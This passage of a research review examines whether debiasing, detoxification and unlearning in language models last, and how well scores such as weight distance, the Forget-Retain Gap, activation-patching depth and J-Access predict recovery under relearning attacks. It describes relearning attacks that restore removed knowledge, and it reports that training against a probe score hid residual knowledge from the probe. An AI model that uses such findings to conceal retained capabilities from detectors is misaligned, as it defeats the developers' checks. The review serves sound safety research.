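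### How far the set changes under fine-tuning

Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 connections before and after two kinds of fine-tuning. One was a debiasing procedure that combined instruction tuning with preference training. The other was training on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the test prompts.

GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top connections after debiasing and 88% to 92% after fine-tuning on Shakespeare. In the larger models, the top connections could change almost completely. For positive statements about "we", Llama-2 kept only 2% of them after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, and Llama-3 kept none after debiasing. But when the researchers ranked connections using the "we" and "they" prompts together, Llama-3 kept 84% after debiasing. Two random sets of 300 connections would share less than 1%.

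Chandna and colleagues also saw noticeable changes in the connections that seemed to carry bias, both after training on Shakespeare and after training on text that said positive things about every nationality. They show the size of these changes only in a graph. They write that the models' bias did not change after the Shakespeare training, even though these connections did. Prama and colleagues describe the opposite in GPT-2 Small, where debiasing can reduce the biased behavior and leave the top connections almost unchanged. How much these connections change is therefore a poor guide to how much bias remains.

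Some of the movement may also be noise in the ranking. If adding two words to a prompt can replace most of the top connections, small changes to the weights might do the same without reorganizing the model. Ranking the connections twice in an unchanged model, with different samples of prompts, would show how much variation to expect. Whatever the cause, a list of connections made before an attack may not describe the model during the attack, as with circuits in other kinds of post-training.

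### What patching costs

Chandna and colleagues patched the top 400 connections in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2, replacing their signals with those from the corrupted prompt. Each cell of the table lists the change in bias, then the change in performance on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences.

| Prompts | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
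|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9%, −22.6% | +8.9%, −3.1% | −9.2%, −2.1% |
| Nationality, with "As expected," | −30.4%, −18.1% | −71.3%, −4.7% | −35.4%, 0.0% |
| Gender, after a mistake | −21.9%, −0.7% | −2.9%, −6.4% | −28.8%, −5.7% |
| Gender, after a miracle | −19.9%, −2.6% | −1.2%, −10.0% | −25.0%, −7.1% |

How well bias can be separated from other abilities depends on the prompt as well as the model. In GPT-2 Large, patching about 0.1% of the connections removed most of the demographic bias for one wording with little other damage, but increased it for the other. For gender, patching harmed grammar more than it reduced bias. Without a comparison with patching random connections, these results don't show how much of the damage comes from patching in general.

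Prama and colleagues made that comparison by patching 1% of the connections. The table shows how much bias fell and how much performance fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

| Model | Bias, top connections | Bias, random connections | HellaSwag, top connections | HellaSwag, random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
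| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

Patching the top-ranked connections affected bias more than patching random ones, so the ranking does reflect relevance to bias. But patching random connections reduced HellaSwag performance about as much, which weakens Prama and colleagues' conclusion that bias is entangled with general language ability. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose enormously in both cases, by about 100,000 in Llama-3 even with the top connections. Patching this many connections evidently breaks the model regardless of which ones are chosen, which makes its bias hard to interpret.

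A narrower edit in the same place can do much less damage. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, ranked attention heads by how sensitive they were to swapping "he" and "she". Jahan then either zeroed the top 20 heads or removed only the four directions in each head's output that changed most when the pronoun changed. The different rankings shared at least 15 of their 20 heads, so the comparison is mostly between two edits at one location.

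In GPT-2, removing the directions reduced the difference in probability between the pronouns from 15.3 to 9.8 points and raised perplexity from 71 to 76. Zeroing the heads reduced the difference to 10.5 points but raised perplexity to 96. In the small model DistilBERT, both edits removed most of the difference, but removing the directions raised perplexity from 13.6 to 14.5, while zeroing the heads raised it to 25.2.

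Jahan used the same set of sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Results on StereoSet, a separate test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, were inconsistent, and GPT-2's preference for stereotypes increased slightly. The edit removes sensitivity to pronouns in Jahan's sentences, which may be only a small part of gender bias.

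### A moral bias acquired in fine-tuning

People tend to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one, even if the person who caused it cared about neither. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested three models for this bias, known as the Knobe effect. They asked each model to rate intention from 0 to 10 in 40 stories with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one.

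The pretrained models rated the two kinds of story almost equally, while the fine-tuned versions showed a clear gap between the ratings. The researchers then ran both versions on the same story and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's. They tried each layer in turn, and the table gives the smallest gap they found.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap with best layer patched |
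|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is localized in a few middle-to-late layers. The patch doesn't show this, because the activations it copies reflect everything the model has computed up to that point. Patching Llama at layer 11 amounts to running the first 11 layers of the pretrained model and the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one. The experiment therefore shows only that the gap depends on changes somewhere in those first 11 layers.

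The patch may also undo many of fine-tuning's other changes. Mistral's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but large changes on individual benchmarks offset each other. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 46.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and rose from 53.4% to 59.3% on the academic exam MMLU. Both scores moved most of the way back to those of the pretrained model. If the patch removes the bias by restoring much of the network to its earlier state, its success is not strong evidence that the bias is separable.

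### Whether debiasing lasts

The results of two 2022 studies seem to conflict on whether debiasing survives further training. Both studies used masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, and one, by Jeoung and Diesner, also used GPT-2.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, debiased seven masked language models in three ways. They removed gender-related directions from the models' activations, trained them on text with the gendered words swapped, or trained them with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. All three methods reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for ordinary tasks, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography, and measured gender bias on those tasks. In the two models they tracked over 5,500 training steps, bias increased on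 every task, in both the debiased and original versions.

The models may have learned the bias afresh from the task data rather than recovered it, although Kaneko and colleagues describe this as relearning. The data contained many more masculine than feminine words, and its labels could also carry stereotypes. Bias also increased in models that nobody had debiased, which supports this explanation. Some of the increase may also reflect the model learning the task, because a new classifier can hardly recognize male surgeons more reliably than female ones before it recognizes surgeons at all.

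Jeoung and Diesner also used word swapping and dropout, then trained the models to detect toxic comments. The online comments came from Jigsaw, which labels them for toxicity, and RtGender, which records the gender of the people whose posts drew the comments. They then measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, which scores a model by the percentage of sentence pairs in which it prefers the stereotyped version. A score of 50% means no preference. The table gives the results for BERT.

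| Debiasing method | Before fine-tuning | After Jigsaw | After RtGender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| Word swapping | 55.3% | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| Dropout | 55.7% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The preference for stereotypes did not return, and Jeoung and Diesner conclude that debiasing is robust to fine-tuning. But the score also fell in the model without debiasing, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the drop. Scores as low as 42% are also not obviously an improvement, because the model now prefers the reverse of the stereotype.

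The same models gave a different result on SEAT, which measures how strongly a model associates male and female names with subjects such as careers and family. On one part of this test, fine-tuning on RtGender made bias much stronger in the BERT model debiased by word swapping, raising the effect from 0.79 to 1.96. In the model without debiasing, the effect fell from 0.93 to −0.27.

The two studies therefore disagree more because of their tasks and measures than because of how durable debiasing is. Kaneko and colleagues looked at decisions on tasks whose data favored men. Jeoung and Diesner looked at general sentence preferences after training on comments, and the Jigsaw comments concern race and sexuality more than gender. Kaneko and colleagues also compared three measures of sentence preference with three measures of task bias across 28 models. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically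 significant before fine-tuning, and one afterwards. A model can easily seem to stay debiased on one measure but not on another.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) gives indirect evidence about what survives fine-tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained adapters to reduce stereotypes in the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using NPO on stereotyped sentences and ordinary training on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. They then added the same adapters to the instruction-tuned versions of these models. The preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 65.2% to 53.6% in Mistral and from 66.0% to 50.8% in Llama. The Llama result was slightly closer to the ideal 50% than the 48.4% achieved with a newly trained adapter.

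Instruction tuning evidently did not change whatever the adapters act on. That would be surprising if bias circuits reorganized as much as the connection rankings imply, so it is another reason to suspect that the rankings exaggerate the change. Liu and colleagues also predict that models fine-tuned from a debiased base model will stay essentially unbiased. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they added the adapters after instruction tuning. A relearning test would debias the base model first and then fine-tune it.

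These studies provide no direct evidence on whether localization predicts how easily fine-tuning restores a social bias, because none of them both locates a bias and measures how quickly it returns. Jeoung and Diesner come closest, since they mapped neurons and attention heads before and after fine-tuning. The largest changes were in the first two layers, and the most influential heads were in different layers afterward. But they measured bias only at the end of training and did not compare a localized bias with a distributed one.

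The Knobe effect might be a good place to start, because the pretrained model is already close to a control that was never taught the bias. Researchers can't easily build such a control for gender bias, since a natural corpus without gender stereotypes is hard to imagine. For the Knobe effect, they could edit the bias out of a fine-tuned model's weights, train the edited and pretrained models on the same data, and compare how quickly the bias appears in each.

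### Toxic language

Toxic language provides clearer evidence that training can suppress a behavior and leave its mechanism in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues on DPO, a form of preference training. Lee's group trained a probe to recognize toxicity in the final layer's activations, then found value vectors in the feedforward blocks that point in the same direction as the probe. Subtracting these vectors reduced toxic output. DPO also reduced it but left the vectors largely unchanged. It made small changes across the network that shifted the activations so that the model bypassed the vectors.

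Toxicity depended on identifiable weights, but the edit that suppressed it was spread across other parts of the model. If the toxic vectors remain, fine-tuning only has to undo the bypass, so toxicity could return quickly even though the edit was widespread.

Atil and colleagues tried to weaken the toxic directions themselves in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first reused an RMU-like objective they had designed for hazardous knowledge, but it lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%. One likely reason is that the direction for toxicity changes with depth. When they trained separate probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

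Their second method therefore uses a different direction at each layer. For toxic text, it minimizes

L_forget = sum over chosen layers i of (h_i · d_i)²,

where h_i is the activation at the last token and d_i is the toxicity direction at layer i. The loss is zero when the activations are at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. With nine layers spread over the early, middle and late parts of the network, this lowered toxicity by 6% to 24%.

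The two methods differ in objective as well as number of layers, so comparing them doesn't prove that several layers are necessary. A further experiment on Llama is better evidence: with the second objective, edits to one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while edits to three or more lowered it further on average. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and combinations with middle and late layers tended to work best. Toxicity therefore seems to be distributed over layers, at least for this kind of edit. Atil and colleagues did not test relearning.

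Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, did. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier learns to tell from the activations at each token whether the text is toxic, while the language model learns to make the two kinds of activations indistinguishable. The language model minimizes

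α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_classifier,

where L_retain measures how far its predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, L_classifier is the classifier's error, and α sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the model for making the classifier fail.

Before any attack, REPO reduced GPT-2 Small's average toxicity score on the toxic set to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. The researchers then fine-tuned the detoxified models on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless examples, which cannot reteach toxic language.

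Sepahvand and colleagues report that REPO stops relearning attacks that defeat existing methods, though they call its robustness only "competitive" when introducing their results. The main relearning comparison uses GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. It measures how toxic the models are after the attack, not how many training steps the toxicity takes to return.

They also looked at which parts of the model REPO had changed, and describe deep edits localized in the neurons that encode toxicity. To illustrate this, they compare the ten feedforward dimensions most aligned with toxicity with ten others on a sample prompt. Of the bias and toxicity experiments, this one comes closest to measuring both location and recovery. But REPO also trains the model to erase the difference between toxic and harmless activations, which the methods based on output probabilities do not attempt. Its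 resistance to relearning could come from this more thorough removal, and the edits could be localized only because the toxic features were.

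## Statistical predictors of recovery across many unlearned models

Most of the experiments so far attack a handful of edited models and compare the results. A few groups have instead studied dozens or hundreds of unlearned models, looking for a score that can be computed before any attack and that ranks the models by how readily the removed material returns. With such a score, developers would not have to attack every candidate model, and they might learn which property of an edit makes removal last.

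These scores describe the edit or what remained after it, not how localized the behavior was beforehand. In the two largest studies, which cover 398 and 150 models, every model was made to forget the same invented authors, and the researchers compared them all with one original model. The initial location of the knowledge therefore can't explain why some of these models recovered faster than others. Testing whether localization predicts recovery would require many behaviors that differ in how localized they are.

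### What a prediction requires

To test a predictor of recovery, researchers score each model on it, attack every model in the same way, and measure recovery. They usually compare the scores with recovery using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Measuring recovery is the harder part, because it requires running the same attack on a control model that was never taught the material. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), the benchmark suite that released the 398 models, makes this comparison and reports a relearning robustness of 0.48, based on the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. A value of 1 would mean that unlearned models gain no more than the control. Models also start the attack from different levels of forgetting, which makes their gains hard to compare.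 Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning and compared checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material. Finally, models badly damaged by unlearning recover little, so including them would make a score that detects damage appear to predict recovery.

A score computed in advance also doesn't account for the attacker's data, which can greatly affect recovery, so at best it predicts how models will rank under one kind of attack. Feng and colleagues found that the course of relearning depended on the unlearning method and on whether the data was multiple-choice questions or running text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten material restored much more of it than fine-tuning on text about the same topic.

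### How far the weights moved

The simplest predictor is the distance between the original and unlearned weights:

distance = √(sum over all weights of (weight after − weight before)²).

If unlearning barely changes a model, a short attack may be enough to reverse the unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers, where they could train a control from scratch. They mainly used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

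The 500 photos in their forget set had to be atypical, because a network usually recognizes a typical photo of an airplane even if it has never seen that photo, so there would be no recovery to measure. Training on the retain set alone raised the accuracy of several unlearned classifiers on these photos from about 50% to nearly 100%, but not that of the control. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with photos that the network had never seen.

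The methods that resisted this attack had generally moved the weights farther. Siddiqui and colleagues show this by comparing graphs for about a dozen methods, without reporting a correlation. They also tested the idea by moving the weights deliberately. One of their new methods, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains the network on the retain set. After one epoch, accuracy on the forgotten photos was 43.5%, and the attack raised it only to 61.1%. Training on the retain set with weight decay but no noise took 100 epochs to reach similar resistance, with 66.1% accuracy after the attack.

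The noise damages the whole network rather than targeting the forgotten photos. The training that follows rebuilds what the network needs for the retain set, which is a little like training a new network. Distance may therefore predict resistance because it reflects how much of the old network is gone. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photos, which fits this explanation.

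The pattern has exceptions. A method that directly maximizes distance became vulnerable on a larger network, ResNet-34, although the researchers suspect this happened because they reused settings from the smaller network. On higher-resolution photos, the network treated with noise reached 78.9% on the forgotten photos after the attack, compared with 63.5% for the control.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity as a predictor. They blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and checked whether accuracy dropped between the two. A drop, called a barrier, suggests that training has reached a different kind of solution. The control had a barrier, while the most vulnerable methods they examined did not. But a method designed to create a barrier moved the weights relatively little and was less resistant than methods that moved them far, so the researchers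 consider the distance the weights move a more reliable predictor.

Neither predictor carries over well to language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* found no barrier in 42 of the 46 unlearned models it checked, so the barrier can't be used to rank those models. Distance can be misleading. Adding random noise to the feedforward weights of Qwen2.5-14B moved them almost as far as a successful unlearning method did. But accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the attack had little to restore. Accuracy didn't rise after the attack, which made the model look robust.

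Within a single unlearning method, models whose weights moved farther can even recover more. The same paper applied gradient difference, NPO and RMU to forget sets of three sizes, in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In all six combinations of method and model, the largest forget set moved the weights farthest and led to at least as much recovery as the smallest. With NPO on the smaller model, distance tripled and recovery almost quadrupled. The size of the forget set also changed, so this doesn't show that distance causes recovery, but a developer who took greater distance as a sign of less recovery would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

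### Which weights the edit changed

*Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, proposes a score based on which weights unlearning changes, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap. The researchers run the original model on samples from the forget set and the retain set and measure how active each weight's input is on the two kinds of text. For every weight W, they then compute

F = |W| × (input activity on forget text) / (input activity on retain text)

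R = |W| × (input activity on retain text) / (input activity on forget text).

F is high for a large weight that matters more for the forget text, and R is high for one that matters more for the retain text. If D is the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

Gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights. In words, the Gap is high when the edit falls mainly on weights that the forget text uses more than the retain text does. The subtraction matters because random noise also overlaps with F. With the first term alone, the noise in Qwen2.5-14B would have scored 0.38 and the successful edit 0.22.

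The argument for the Gap depends on inactive inputs. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its output multiplied by its input. If an attacker trains on retain data and a weight's input is inactive on that data, the gradient is zero and the weight keeps the value it had after unlearning. Lost inputs slowed recovery in the earlier 100-input illustration for the same reason.

This explains why the edited weight doesn't change back, but the behavior could still return through other weights whose inputs are active. Most inputs are also somewhat active on both kinds of text. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with forget data would reactivate the inactive inputs, so they tested the Gap under that stronger attack, one epoch of training on the forget and retain sets together. If the Gap still predicts recovery there, inactive inputs can't fully explain why it works.

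The test used 30 models covering five unlearning methods, three sizes of the TOFU forget set, and two Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers excluded collapsed models and measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength. A higher Gap score went with less recovery (correlation −0.78), and so did a higher distance score, but more weakly (−0.36).

One of the five methods, Forget-Retain Pruning, was the researchers' own and was built on the same principle. It ranks weights by F, with a penalty for high R and a bonus for size, then sets the top 3% of the feedforward weights to zero. Without the six models unlearned with this method, the correlation was still −0.74 for the Gap and only −0.10 for distance. Excluding them matters because a score that favored this method could look good merely because the method works.

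The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models that were meant to forget the largest set of authors. Higher extraction strength means the model remembers more. Utility combines several measures of performance on everything else.

| Model | Distance | Gap × 100 | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught control | – | – | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
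| RMU | 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.442 | 0.082 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | 0.269 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.275 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111.3 | 2.083 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

The Gap clearly separates the two pruning methods from the three dense ones, which change almost every weight slightly, but it barely distinguishes the dense methods from one another. RMU and NPO have nearly the same score, yet recovery was far greater after RMU. Across all nine dense models of this size, models with a higher Gap did not tend to recover less, based on the published scores. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because most unlearning methods in use are dense.

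One of the paper's reported correlations doesn't match the scores in its appendix. For the 15 smaller models, the paper reports correlations of −0.92 for the Gap and −0.56 for distance. Recalculating from the appendix scores gives the same value for distance but about −0.66 for the Gap, and rounding can't explain the difference. The Gap's correlation is still stronger than distance's on these models, but by much less than the paper reports.

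Forget-Retain Pruning resists relearning but considerably lowers utility, which is 0.408 in the table, compared with 0.593 for the control. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 42.9%, and training on retain data did not raise that score. With RMU, the score rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But Forget-Retain Pruning also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU left it at 78.2%.

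The researchers checked whether Forget-Retain Pruning was only trading utility for robustness. Among smaller models with similar utility, recovery after RMU was roughly two to five times as large as after Forget-Retain Pruning. The advantage over Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons, is less clear. When the researchers increased the penalty for high R until the two pruning methods had similar utility on the smaller model, the average rises in extraction strength were close (0.102 and 0.113). On the larger model, Forget-Retain Pruning had a clear advantage (0.102 compared with 0.257), but its utility was slightly lower.

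The protection also fades as the attack continues. After ten epochs, extraction strength reached 0.752 with Forget-Retain Pruning, 0.820 with NPO and 0.999 with RMU. The control, which had to learn the answers from scratch, reached only 0.365, so pruning the selected weights evidently left a good deal in the model that helped the attack restore the answers.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also measures whether an edit is selective, but by how it changes the model's sensitivity instead of where the changed weights are. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient over a set of texts, which shows how strongly the loss on those texts depends on that weight. It compares these averages before and after unlearning, separately for the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text.

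Among 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge, a larger shift on the forget set correlated with more recovery (a correlation of 0.65). If larger changes made removal last, the correlation would be negative. It is positive partly because three of the methods changed almost nothing, so those models had no forgotten knowledge to recover. Three other models had collapsed. The remaining five all shifted a lot and recovered between 6 and 30 percentage points.

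Only RMU affected this model more on the forget set than on related material, and the difference was small (7.1% versus 6.0%). Its variant Adaptive-RMU affected both about equally. The model recovered 30 points after Adaptive-RMU and 27 after RMU, so on this measure the slightly more selective edit gave little extra protection. Selectivity also depends on the model. RMU affected related material at least as much as the forget set in Zephyr-7B, and it changed almost nothing in Qwen3-32B.

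### How deep the erasure goes

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed a score that tests whether the knowledge is still in the unlearned model, which scores based on weight changes can't show directly. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original model and check whether the original can still produce the answer from them.

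Because the original model might supply the answer itself, the researchers first copy activations from a never-taught control, one layer at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops. Call this drop D_control. Layers where it is 0.05 or less don't count. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model to get D_unlearned. The Unlearning Depth Score is

depth = (sum over layers of D_unlearned) / (sum over layers of D_control),

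where each D_unlearned is limited to the range from 0 to D_control. A score of 0 means that the original model can read the answer from the unlearned model's activations as easily as from its own. A score of 1 means that they help no more than the activations of a model that never learned it. Hong and colleagues lacked this baseline when they restored parts of unlearned models to distinguish retrieval from storage.

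In one example, a model had learned to answer "I don't know" when asked about an invented author's genre (historical fiction). At layer 13, the drop was 1.299 with the control's activations and 0.299 with the unlearned model's. The depth score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the information was still there. A simpler method, which converts each layer's activations directly into words, gave an erasure score of 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information enough that the simpler method missed most of it, but the original model's later layers could still use it.

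Lee and colleagues (a different group from the two discussed earlier) tested the depth score on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The score almost perfectly separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, and the best threshold was 0.77. They then scored 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. When they picked each method's best configuration without using the depth score, only two of the eight scored above 0.77.

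Depth also varied within a single model. After one model learned to answer "I don't know", its average score was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial when the correct answer is yes, but is unrelated to answers such as names or book titles.

One epoch of training on the forget set restored many models' answers but changed their depth scores little. Lee and colleagues measured only this stability, and a score can remain stable under fine-tuning without predicting which models will recover. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a depth score taken before an attack strongly predicts durable erasure, so that developers could skip the attack. The score is also capped at 1, so it can't distinguish clean erasure from activations that unlearning has wrecked.

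### How close the answer is to the output

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different score, J-Access, predicts recovery. J-Access estimates how often a forgotten author's name is available inside the model when the model doesn't produce it. The idea is that knowledge close to the output needs less fine-tuning to restore.

To read the activations h at a middle layer, they use the Jacobian lens. It averages, over ordinary text, how a small change at that layer affects a later one. The result is a matrix J that approximates everything the layers in between do. They then convert the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

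token scores = U · norm(J · h),

where U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into words, and norm is the rescaling it applies first. The prompts refer to an author without giving the name. A prompt counts as a hit if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. If A is the share of hits among prompts on which the model doesn't give the name, then

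J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_control) / (A_original − A_control).

A model that has kept as much access as the original scores 1, and one at the level of the never-taught control scores 0.

The median access score across all 398 models was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored higher than the control. Unlearning methods differed widely, with a median of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for training the model to answer "I don't know". Models with higher access scores tended to have lower depth scores (a correlation of −0.72), which is reassuring because the two scores work quite differently.

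For the prediction test, Song and colleagues attacked a subset of the models, chosen to cover different methods and degrees of forgetting. They fine-tuned each model and the control on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct one rose to at least half of the original model's score. Excess revival is the share of revived answers minus the control's share. They also counted the steps until the average probability of the correct answers reached half of its original value.

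| Comparison with J-Access before the attack | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps to recovery | −0.70 |
| Excess revival | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for forgetting and utility before the attack | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Excess revival, only models that passed the test of forgetting | +0.18 |

Models with more residual access recovered in fewer steps and to a greater extent. The −0.70 correlation is the most striking figure but not the most secure. A model that still gives the correct answers a fairly high probability has less to recover, and Song and colleagues adjusted for the initial degree of forgetting only in the analysis of excess revival. The correlation within methods is better evidence, because it can't result from some methods being worse than others. It was positive for all eight methods, and it rose to +0.71 with a version of J-Access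 that also includes a search for words from the answers.

The prediction was weakest for models that had passed the test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing. J-Access also did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, the version of J-Access fixed in advance ranked the returned fact higher 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking facts by the probability of the correct answer before the attack did slightly better, at 58.2%.

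Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share. Training on a few facts would then reopen the pathway for the rest, so recovery would depend more on the pathway's condition than on any one fact. The results fit this explanation, but noise could also explain them, because a measurement from a single prompt may be too unreliable to predict anything, unlike an average over many prompts.

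### Training against the score

If residual access predicts recovery, reducing it during unlearning might make removal last longer. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the unlearning objective that penalizes residual access, and ran three random seeds at each penalty strength. The table compares their results with those of existing models that had high or low depth scores.

| Model | J-Access | Depth | Answers revived |
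|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access but increased recovery. The models had apparently learned to keep the names out of the top ten tokens while preserving what the attack needed. A developer can therefore use J-Access to check a model only if the unlearning procedure didn't train the model to lower that score. Fel and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained models against a fixed concept detector.

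The contrast between deep and shallow unlearning is the clearest in any of these studies. When gradient difference was used on the same facts, almost none of the answers came back after deep unlearning, but most did after shallow unlearning. The deep version also had higher utility (0.56 compared with 0.44), so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper gives no utility figures for RMU, so general damage remains a possible explanation there.

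However, these few models were picked from the extremes, and depth seems to track recovery less closely in the middle of the scale. Depth hardly changed as the penalty increased, but recovery rose by ten percentage points. The DPO model was only slightly deeper than the models trained with a penalty, yet it recovered far less of its knowledge. A depth score seems informative near 0 or 1, but a score around 0.75 is compatible with a wide range of recovery.

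### Confounding, TOFU and small samples

Unlearning methods differ in many ways at once, including which weights they change, how much damage they do and what they train the model to answer instead. A score that only identified the method could therefore appear to predict recovery. This is a particular problem for the Gap, because its 30 models come from only five methods and it mostly succeeds at separating pruning from dense training. The researchers compared pairs of methods at equal utility, equal sparsity and equal distance, but in separate experiments. At equal distance, for example, Forget-Retain Pruning had lower utility than Selective Pruning, so some of its advantage could come from doing more damage.

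The samples are also small. Even if the 30 models were independent, a correlation of −0.36 would be consistent with anything from no relationship to about −0.65. For the correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models in the TRIAGE comparison, the plausible range is from near zero to about 0.9. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compared several internal scores with the success of four attacks on 44 or 45 unlearned models. Among verified unlearning runs, the relationship was both statistically significant and stable only for an attack that puts information in the prompt. None of the four attacks involved fine-tuning, but the result suggests that a predictor for one attack may not work for another.

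Almost all the evidence for the Gap, J-Access and the depth score comes from TOFU, where researchers plant the facts by fine-tuning. The scores may behave differently on hazardous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, most unlearning on TOFU hardly changed the models' sensitivity to any kind of text, but many of the same methods caused large shifts when they targeted hazardous knowledge.

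Experiments on image generators show that the choice of dataset can change the result. *UNO* (2025) attacked unlearned generators with 20 examples of the forgotten class and compared them with a control retrained without that class. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control did on handwritten digits, but more on photos of celebrities. Testing only the digits would therefore have led to the conclusion that all of the methods resist relearning. Each figure comes from a single attack.
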